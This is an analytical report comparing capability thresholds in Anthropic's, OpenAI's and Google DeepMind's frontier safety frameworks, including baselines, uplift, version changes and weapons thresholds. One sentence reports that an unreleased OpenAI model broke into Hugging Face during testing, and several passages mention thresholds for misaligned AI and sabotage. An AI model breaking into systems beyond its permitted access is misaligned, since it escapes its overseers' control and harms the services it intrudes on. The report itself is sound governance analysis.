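# Comparing capability thresholds across AI developers' frontier safety frameworks

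## What frontier safety frameworks are and what a threshold does in them

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer explains how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and how it responds to what it finds. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A developer that finds such an ability in a model should then strengthen the model's safeguards.

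Between September and November 2026, two developers announced that they had reached such a threshold. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the company's two levels. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended investor prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. According to the filing, as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had written in the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not believe the model met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

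The two announcements mean different things. OpenAI gave a verdict on one model, whereas Anthropic forecast where its research was heading and considered its newest released model still below the threshold. A regulator who records both as "a model crossed a danger threshold" would be wrong about Anthropic's.

### Three frameworks and their current versions

The most important frameworks to compare are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, applies to the Gemini models. Each company uses different terms.

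| Framework | Current version | Risk areas with thresholds | Names of the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) | 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026 | Non-novel chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | Capability or usage thresholds, with no numbered scale; CB-1 and CB-2 for the two weapons thresholds |
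| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 15, 2025; rewrite announced August 18, 2026 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN); cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment | Critical Capability Level (CCL); a lower Tracked Capability Level (TCL) in two areas |

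The risk areas already fail to line up. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI has none for manipulation. ("Misaligned" describes an AI system that pursues goals its developer did not intend.)

Older comparisons mislead because they cover outdated versions. METR's survey, for example, uses Google's version 3.0 and Anthropic's version 2.2, both since replaced. Google's current version is 3.1. It is first in the list of four on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page, and *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) found on September 23 that it was still the newest. The contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, include assessments against TCLs, a category that Google introduced only in 3.1.

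OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The rewrite was prompted by Astra's cyber results and by an unreleased OpenAI model breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing. When OpenAI placed Astra at Critical two weeks later, it still linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced Version 2. The posts from October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include no new framework, and neither does the outline of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18. No rewritten version had come to light by early December, so Version 2 is the text to compare, although OpenAI has called it out of date.

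### From a feared harm to a safeguard

The three companies use different terms but reason in the same order. They begin with a harm they fear and describe the ability a model would need to contribute to it. They then test for that ability, decide whether the model has it, and apply safeguards if it does.

Google describes the early steps in the most detail. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, and defines each critical capability level (CCL) as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have for that to happen. OpenAI writes a "threat model" for each risk area, which an internal Safety Advisory Group approves before OpenAI uses it to set thresholds. Basing thresholds on capabilities is useful because a developer can test for them before releasing a model, whereas the harm would appear only afterwards.

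Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. It tests later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and if it believes the change could undermine its earlier case that the risk was acceptable. During the tests, it tries to give the model extra computing time and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), because users will build such systems too. It also sets an "alert threshold" somewhat below each CCL, meant to signal that a model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google must examine it more closely, but this does not establish that the model has the dangerous ability. If Google judges that the model is still far from the CCL, it may move the alert threshold instead. Anthropic commits to less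 in advance, writing in the RSP that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

The company then makes a judgment about its own product. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A well-informed outsider can accept a company's estimate of the risk and still doubt its judgment about which threshold a model has crossed. In November 2026, METR used its access to extensive non-public data to examine Anthropic's case on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low,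 but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Developers also differ in what they do when the evidence is inconclusive. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI wrote only that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It paused work on the model for that reason, and reached the firmer September finding after further evaluations. A developer makes a precautionary designation when it treats a model as over a threshold because it cannot show that the model is under it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) instead determined on its policy's update page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, though it admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report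 on the model's potential for sabotage. With the same kind of doubt, one company can therefore report that a model may have crossed a threshold and another that it has not.

Safeguards come in two kinds. Security safeguards protect the model weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. RAND, a research institute, grades this protection by security level (SL), based on how strong an attacker it can withstand. Deployment safeguards limit what people can get out of a model that the developer still controls. Anthropic's include classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), special access for trusted users, and payments to people who report ways around the blocks.

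Developers differ in how tightly a threshold binds them to these safeguards. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before deployment and for a Critical model during development, regardless of its release plans. Google recommends a security level for each CCL but also accepts a different level if it judges that level adequate. Anthropic loosened the link between thresholds and safeguards in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. Since version 3.0, it has separated the measures it plans to take itself from more demanding ones it recommends to the whole industry, and it states that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That may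 well be right about competition, but the change also means that readers can no longer tell from an RSP threshold alone what Anthropic is bound to do.

Safeguards also depend on the release condition, meaning who can access a model and how. A developer can keep a model for internal use, offer it to vetted customers, open it to the public, or publish the weights for download. Publishing the weights is hard to undo because the developer cannot recall copies. Google requires deployment safeguards against misuse only for external release, so the company can use a model over its cyber threshold internally without them. In September 2026, it restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, and withheld it from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic went further on November 30. *Anthropic is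 pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The RSP allows Anthropic to do this even when no threshold requires it, so a restricted release alone is weak evidence that a model has crossed one.

### Uplift and the baseline it needs

Many misuse thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. The baseline defines what "without it" means, and it differs between developers. For known biological and chemical threats, OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google's is a world with no generative AI.

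The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose biology graduates complete a difficult laboratory procedure 10 percent of the time with the tools of 2021, 20 percent with the best models of 2023, and 30 percent with a new model. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points against the 2021 baseline and 10 against the 2023 one. A company that regards 15 points as significant would conclude from the same test results that the model crosses the threshold against the 2021 baseline but not against the 2023 one. None of the three frameworks attaches a figure like 15 points to these thresholds, so the baseline still affects the result but its effect is harder to see.

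All three baselines stay fixed. If developers instead measured each model against a competitor's latest, every release could look like a small step while the total help available to an attacker kept growing. Google may still consider what other public models can do at a later stage, when it decides whether the remaining risk of a model over a misuse threshold is acceptable. It reasons that its own release adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Google could therefore judge a Gemini model over a threshold acceptable to release partly because a competitor's model is just as dangerous.

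### From voluntary policy to legal duty

METR introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on September 19 of that year. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18 (OpenAI, 2023). Google DeepMind became the third frontier company with a framework in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

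At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish frontier safety frameworks. Four more joined later. The commitments called for thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, but let each company set its own. Thresholds now vary between companies largely for this reason. For instance, METR's survey found that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, while most other developers describe dangerous abilities in words.

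The companies have also kept revising their frameworks. Anthropic issued five editions of the RSP between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and some of the revisions changed the thresholds themselves. Version 3.0 described AI that would compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic found that readers could take this to mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers, and clarified in version 3.1 that it meant capabilities. The two readings differ greatly, because doubling the work that goes into research does not necessarily double the resulting progress. In version 3.3, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A statement that a Claude model is "below the threshold" is therefore clear only if it specifies the version of the RSP.

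Anthropic still describes the RSP as voluntary, but a California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires the largest developers to publish a framework of some kind. The European Union's Code of Practice also asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers. Anthropic handles legal requirements that go beyond the RSP in separate compliance papers. OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28 to show how its practices match the California and European rules, and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The risk tiers in the new document cover cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but the last two are not among the three areas that OpenAI tracks in the Preparedness Framework. An official who wants to compare OpenAI's thresholds with another developer's therefore has to reconcile two lists first.

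## Splitting each threshold into parts that can be compared

Two thresholds in the same risk area can differ in several ways at once. Developers usually write a threshold as one long sentence that combines a harm, the person the model helps, how much it helps, and often more. Readers who compare whole sentences tend to notice the most striking phrase and miss the rest. Splitting each sentence into the same parts and comparing those one by one is more reliable.

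| Part | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Source | Developer, framework version, date and name of the threshold |
| Harm | The event the developer fears, and how large it must be |
| Actor | Who uses the model: a novice, an expert team, a state, or nobody if the model acts alone |
| Size of help | The word or number for how much difference the model makes |
| Baseline | What the actor would have without the model |
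| Tools | Whether the model may use other software, such as a browser or code |
| Safeguards | Whether refusals and filters are on or off when the developer judges the model |
| Type | A capability, an outcome, a way of using the model, or a benchmark score |

The entries should stay close to the framework's own words. Where a framework doesn't specify a part of the threshold, the entry should be "none". Filling the gap from another developer's framework would make the two appear to agree when they do not.

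Developers rarely put a number on how much help a model must give to reach a threshold. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, criticize words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant" because readers can interpret them differently. They found a few exceptions. Magic, a smaller developer, refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI's 2023 trial framework suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company later removed that figure.

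Tools and safeguards are easy to overlook. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity mentions a "tool-augmented model", while its High threshold mentions only "the model". Safeguards can differ even when the underlying model is the same, as with the two configurations of one model that Anthropic released in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for general use, blocks high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a weapons test on it would measure the blocks as much as the model's capabilities. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those blocks and went only to a small number of trusted partners.

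The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is short enough to show the method.

| Part | Entry for CB-1 |
|---|---|
| Source | Anthropic, RSP 3.4, July 8, 2026, "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production" |
| Harm | Someone makes or obtains, and then deploys, a weapon "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
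| Actor | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree |
| Size of help | "Significantly"; no number |
| Baseline | None |
| Tools | None |
| Safeguards | None |
| Type | Capability |

Three of the eight entries are "none". The missing baseline matters most, because Anthropic gives one for its novel weapons threshold (CB-2), and a hurried reader could assume that it covers both thresholds.

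Summaries are a poor substitute for the policy text because they can omit parts of a threshold. In the system card (technical report) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes CB-1 as the ability to "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. This description leaves out deploying the weapon, which the policy includes, so a model that helped only with synthesis could fit the summary without clearly fitting the policy.

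### Why thresholds of different types can disagree

A capability-based threshold describes what the model can do. For example, a model can meet OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". An outcome-based threshold describes the added harm expected. Google's cyber threshold, for example, requires enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale".

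Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how a system is used. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more permissions. Benchmark thresholds are the easiest to check, but a score matters only if the test resembles the danger. Some frameworks combine types of threshold. Meta's, for instance, starts from an outcome, describes a scenario that leads to it, and lists the abilities a model would need to cause it.

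*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google's, as worded in version 3.0 of Google's framework (September 2025). Suppose a model can break into an ordinary company network without human help. Under a capability-based threshold, a successful test may be enough. Under an outcome-based one, the developer still has to estimate how many attackers who now fail for lack of skill would use the model. For the same ability, the expected harm also depends on how well the targets defend themselves and on whether the developer offers the model to fifty vetted security firms or publishes its weights.

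Conversely, a model that writes convincing scam messages might fall far short of any threshold for breaking into networks but still add a great deal of harm if millions of people can use it. Jackson and colleagues make the related criticism that industry thresholds focus too much on novel attacks and may miss gradual changes in common ones.

Google's own safeguards, such as a filter it adds, should not affect whether a model reaches Google's threshold. According to the framework text in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google looks for capability levels at which models could pose severe risk "without additional mitigations". A worldwide improvement in network defences could still affect whether a model reaches the threshold.

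### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Capability is easier to test than harm, but harm is what people care about. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way to use both. It defines a risk threshold as a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. US aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An AI version might limit how much a model may raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

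They recommend that companies proceed in three steps:

1. Define risk thresholds, and so decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Use them to help set capability thresholds. A company builds a risk model, which traces the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. It also identifies safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit.
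3. Rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to develop or release a model.

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds help align a company's conduct with public concern and direct safety spending consistently. Thresholds also make motivated reasoning harder, since a company that has already fixed a limit cannot so easily decide that its new product's risk is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and a hard limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Someone must also decide how to weigh harms against benefits, and the researchers consider regulators the most legitimate body to do so. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

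They give a smaller role to compute thresholds, which are based on the number of calculations used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Because training compute is a poor proxy for danger, they would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold based on unreliable risk estimates still depends on those estimates, but they are harder to see because the threshold describes only what a model can do. This approach has an advantage over estimating risk afresh at each release, but only if the company publishes its risk model in advance so that outsiders can challenge the assumptions.

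Later research has mostly developed the second step. In 2025, Murray and colleagues set out a six-step method for estimating the expected harm from an attack scenario. Anterola and colleagues applied it to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and explicitly placed their cyber calculation in Koessler's second step. Their cyber figures rest partly on illustrative values they chose themselves, and they found too little evidence to support a numerical threshold for biological weapons. Jackson and colleagues proposed Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of many events and update them as new evidence arrives, and sketched how one could work for phishing.

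Company practice has changed less. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), capability thresholds are still the most common way to decide whether a frontier AI risk is acceptable. Anterola and colleagues add that companies have set these thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. Companies have thus largely adopted the third step without showing that they did the work that should come before it.

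### How a moving baseline hides growing risk

An invented example shows why the baseline entry matters. Suppose amateurs succeed at a dangerous laboratory task 5 percent of the time without AI, each new model raises their success rate by 4 percentage points, and a company treats an uplift of 10 points as significant.

| Model | Success rate | Gain over the previous model | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
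| No AI | 5% | | |
| A | 9% | 4 points | 4 points |
| B | 13% | 4 points | 8 points |
| C | 17% | 4 points | 12 points |
| D | 21% | 4 points | 16 points |
| E | 25% | 4 points | 20 points |

Model C crosses the threshold when the baseline is no AI. If each model is instead compared with the previous one, none crosses it, even though amateurs with Model E succeed five times as often as they did without AI. If five different companies had built the models, each could truthfully report that it had added only 4 points.

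*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it. In a January 2026 paper, Jackson and colleagues likewise object to comparing new models with earlier AI instead of with people working without AI. They say most frameworks make this comparison and warn that it can encourage "a gradual normalization of intolerable risks".

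The cyber thresholds they quote only partly support this. Amazon measures uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools", a baseline that rises as public models improve, but OpenAI's two cyber thresholds involve no comparison. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use fixed baselines where they give any, so for them the criticism applies better to the later decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

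Developers have a serious reason to consider other models at that stage. If an attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model prevents little harm and denies everyone else its benefits. Developers call the risk that a release adds to what already exists "marginal risk". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this argument to models whose weights anyone can download, and concludes that a release adds minimal risk if it merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. It also acknowledges that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available, and that a comparison on release day does not establish how much harm may follow.

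The argument is reasonable for a single release but fails when every company uses it, because each can point to the others. It also rewards a company for finding that its own contribution is small. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, identified this incentive in Anthropic's older policy, which let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

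Anthropic's current policy partly addresses this problem. If the company finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how the comparison with competitors affected its assessment. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is limited. These rules make the total risk harder to hide, though they don't reduce it. Someone comparing frameworks should likewise record both the uplift over a fixed baseline and the difference from current rivals.

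### Matching thresholds by label

The label "Critical" is misleading because Google applies it to all of its main thresholds, while OpenAI applies it only to the higher of its two levels. Jackson and colleagues' table puts the label beside both Google's cyber threshold and OpenAI's higher one. But Anterola and colleagues compared the descriptions and concluded that Google's threshold describes roughly the same harm as OpenAI's High, and that OpenAI's Critical has no Google equivalent.

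The numbers in thresholds' names are also a poor guide for comparing them. Google's cyber threshold was called "Level 1" in version 3.0 of its framework, but there was no Level 2. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 concern different weapons and different actors, so they are not lower and higher levels on a single scale.

A threshold's name can also change while its content stays the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a threshold called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities". In version 3.4, the same description appears under "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". Someone comparing the two versions by name would count one threshold as removed and another as added.

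### Comparing different versions

Anthropic's RSP shows how quickly a comparison can go out of date: four of its five versions from 2026 changed a threshold.

| Version | In effect from (2026) | Main change to the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | February 24 | Rewrote the policy; split chemical and biological weapons into novel and non-novel; added sabotage; dropped radiological and nuclear weapons; replaced two AI research thresholds with one |
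| 3.1 | April 2 | Clarified that the AI research threshold means doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities |
| 3.2 | April 29 | None; gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Specified that constant or slowing AI progress does not meet the AI research threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI |

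Anthropic's May revision is a good test of the template. Until then, a model crossed the novel-weapons threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, obtain and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The weapons now need only have the potential for consequences comparable to COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model must also be able to replace world-leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, which makes it harder to reach. Whether the threshold became stricter overall therefore depends on the model.

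Anthropic used the revised wording, about replacing rare experts, when it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2. This does not show that the model would have fallen short under the February wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is useful for checking the wording behind a verdict because it has separate sections on the revised thresholds for novel weapons and AI research.

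The AI research threshold changed more fundamentally. Version 3.0 defined it by what "a model" could do. In version 3.4 it can be met in two ways, and Zinner notes that one of them concerns the pace of improvement across models. This is why Anthropic could declare the threshold met in November without saying that any existing model had met it.

Comparisons that were accurate when written can mislead within weeks. Jackson and colleagues' January table includes a description of dangerous cyber abilities from version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic wrote in that version that the exact threshold was not yet clear, and it dropped the category in February. The opening of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) should also be quoted with care, because it contains a firmer commitment on safeguards that Anthropic dropped in version 3.0.

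A careful comparison records both the policy's version and the date the reader checked the linked documents, because a policy can depend on documents that change separately. For example, version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP lists better internal testing for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) among the measures the company plans for its AI research threshold. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed a related goal on October 6, 2026, and removed it from the roadmap on October 19, while the RSP stayed at version 3.4.

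### Reading silence as permission

Anthropic's RSP has no cyber threshold, but the company addresses cyber risk in other ways. Claude Fable 5 blocks high-risk cyber tasks, and Jackson and colleagues found risk tiers for cyberattacks in Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company uses to meet legal obligations.

Treating these precautions as commitments under the RSP would be just as wrong, because Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's cyber safeguards without crossing or rewriting any threshold in that policy. The correct entry for cyberattacks in the RSP is "no threshold", with the safeguards and the other framework recorded separately.

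## Comparing the biological and chemical weapons thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a threshold for models that would help people with modest skills or means carry out a biological or chemical attack. Anthropic's is CB-1, OpenAI's is High, and Google's is the Critical Capability Level (CCL) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI each also have a higher threshold for more advanced threats, CB-2 and Critical respectively.

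Google also has two levels, but the one it added, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), is below the CCL. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the TCL closely resembles the CCL, except that it applies to "significant" rather than "severe" harm. Although the CCL is the higher of Google's two levels, its content is comparable to the lower levels in the other frameworks, CB-1 and High. Google has no counterpart to CB-2 or Critical.

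### The lower thresholds

| Part | Anthropic: CB-1 | OpenAI: High | Google: CBRN CCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | RSP 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Preparedness Framework, Version 2, April 15, 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 17, 2026 |
| Harm | Someone makes or obtains, and then deploys, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Someone creates a known biological or chemical threat | CBRN attacks that do severe harm |
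| Actor | People with a basic technical background | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | Low- to medium-resourced actors |
| Size of help | "Significantly" | "Meaningful" | Enough to pose a material risk |
| Baseline | None | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | No generative AI |
| Safeguards | None | None | Google judges the model without added safeguards |
| Type | Capability | Capability | Mainly outcome |

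The companies' thresholds don't all cover the same weapons. Google includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026. OpenAI lists them as a "Research Category", an area it studies without setting a threshold. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A statement that a Gemini model is below the CBRN threshold therefore covers more kinds of weapon than a similar statement about a Claude or GPT model.

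**Who is helped.** Anthropic and OpenAI describe nearly the same person, and neither means a complete beginner. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. OpenAI's "novice" must have some relevant training, so a software engineer who never studied biology would fit Anthropic's description better.

Neither company states how many such people a model must be able to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of Version 2, points out that High could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. If a million people had the necessary background, that would be the difference between a hundred potential attackers and a million. The same objection applies to CB-1.

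Google describes its actors by their resources instead of their training. An experienced virologist working alone on a small budget is a low-resourced actor but not a novice, so a model that helped only the virologist could count toward Google's threshold without counting toward the other two thresholds.

**Baseline.** On this point, OpenAI and Google are closer to each other than to Anthropic. Capable chatbots were not yet widely available in 2021, so comparing a model with the tools of that year should give much the same result as comparing it with a world without generative AI. CB-1 has no stated baseline, so Anthropic could compare a new Claude model with a textbook, with the models of 2023 or with whatever people can download today.

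OpenAI's High threshold covers creating a biological or chemical threat, whereas CB-1 also includes deploying it. A model that helped a novice create such a threat but not deploy it could therefore meet High without clearly meeting CB-1.

The size of the harm is harder to compare. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework repeats the High wording as "Tier 2" but includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 300 people would count as severe in the second document but not the first, even though the threshold text is the same.

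Anthropic gives no figure for "catastrophic damages". Its examples of the related term "catastrophic risk" include existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. Few known chemical weapons could cause harm of that kind, so CB-1 presumably covers smaller events, but the policy does not specify how much smaller. Google's distinction between "significant" and "severe" harm is also not enough on its own to classify an attack that kills 300 people.

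CB-1 and High are similar enough for a rough comparison, as long as the reader notes the missing baseline and the difference over deployment. Google's CCL is a looser match because whether a model reaches it can depend on the budget of the people the model helps and on an estimate of harm.

### The upper thresholds

| Part | Anthropic: CB-2 | OpenAI: Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Source | RSP 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Preparedness Framework, Version 2, April 15, 2025 |
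| Harm | A novel weapon that could have consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | A "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or a regulated or novel biological threat that the model produces itself |
| Actor | A well-resourced team | An expert, or nobody |
| Size of help | The model replaces a world-leading specialist | The model enables the expert, or completes the work without human intervention |
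| Baseline | The best AI models of 2023, given as an example | None in the threshold itself |
| Tools | None | Laboratory tools and equipment, for the automated route only |
| Safeguards | None | None |
| Type | Capability | Capability |

The upper thresholds match less well than the lower ones, mainly because the companies disagree about what the model must contribute. The harms they describe are fairly similar. OpenAI compares its novel threat to a new "Class A" agent, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's term for agents that kill many of those infected and spread easily. It expects that such a threat could cause millions of deaths, as COVID-19 did.

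Anthropic based CB-2 on the scarcity of world-leading specialists. A model meets the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to complete the whole process, from design to deployment, without recruiting one of these specialists. Anthropic's example of such a team has millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities.

OpenAI's Critical threshold can be met in two ways, and neither requires the model to replace a rare specialist. Consider three invented models:

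- Model P operates laboratory equipment and produces a known, regulated biological agent without human help. It meets Critical. It does not meet CB-2, because the agent is not novel.
- Model Q enables a leading specialist to develop a dangerous new agent that the specialist could not have developed alone, but it is of little use to anyone less skilled. It meets Critical, but not CB-2.
- Model R gives a team of recent graduates the abilities of a leading specialist. It meets CB-2, and it also meets Critical if OpenAI counts the graduates as experts.

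Model R is the difficult case because OpenAI doesn't define "expert" in the threshold. If "expert" includes recent PhD graduates, nearly every model that meets CB-2 should also meet Critical, and Critical is the easier threshold to reach. If it means only the world's leading specialists, Model R might meet CB-2 but not Critical, because those specialists may not need its help. A regulator who wants to treat the two thresholds as equivalent would have to ask OpenAI which meaning it intends.

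Google has no separate threshold for any of these cases. It could count Model R toward the CCL if it regarded a team with millions of dollars as "medium-resourced". But a model that helped only very well-funded programs could stay below both of Google's levels, no matter how dangerous the weapons were.

### How Anthropic reworded its upper threshold

Anthropic has described its upper threshold in three ways since May 2025. The oldest of these, CBRN-4, comes from Anthropic's version 2.2.

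| Version | Who is helped | What the model does | How large a harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.2, May 2025 | Moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | "Substantially" raises their ability to develop weapons, for example through novel designs or faster existing processes | No size in the policy's table of thresholds |
| RSP 3.0, February 2026 | Threat actors such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing | "Significantly" helps them | Far worse than COVID-19 |
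| RSP 3.3, May 2026 | A well-resourced team without a leading specialist | Replaces the specialist | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Under the earlier wording, an expert team that uses a chatbot to read papers faster or fix its code has arguably received significant help, even if the model contributes nothing the team could not have done itself. A threshold that such routine assistance can meet does not distinguish dangerous models from others.

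The May revision fixed this by naming the obstacle a model has to remove. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company documents, notes that Anthropic described the new wording in its Claude Opus 4.8 system card as a clarification, not a substantive revision. That description is fair for the change to the kind of help covered, because Anthropic probably never meant to include faster reading. It is harder to accept for the change to the level of harm, which no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19.

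The revision also meant that a literal reader could have concluded that many existing models were over the threshold in April but not in June, though the models had not changed. Anthropic lowered the required harm at the same time, which counts against the suspicion that it simply wanted a threshold its models would not reach. Still, a company that finds its models over a threshold as written can either strengthen safeguards or rewrite the threshold, and outsiders cannot easily judge whether a rewrite was justified unless the company publishes how its models fare under both wordings.

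The lower threshold changed less. In May 2025, when it was called CBRN-3, it already covered significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. The later version narrowed the threshold by removing radiological and nuclear weapons and adding a requirement that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

### What the companies decided about their models

| Model | Date | Decision |
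|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic applied the safeguards for CBRN-3 as a precaution |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | CB-1 likely crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | Has CB-1 capabilities; below CB-2 |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | OpenAI treated it as High |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution; not Critical |
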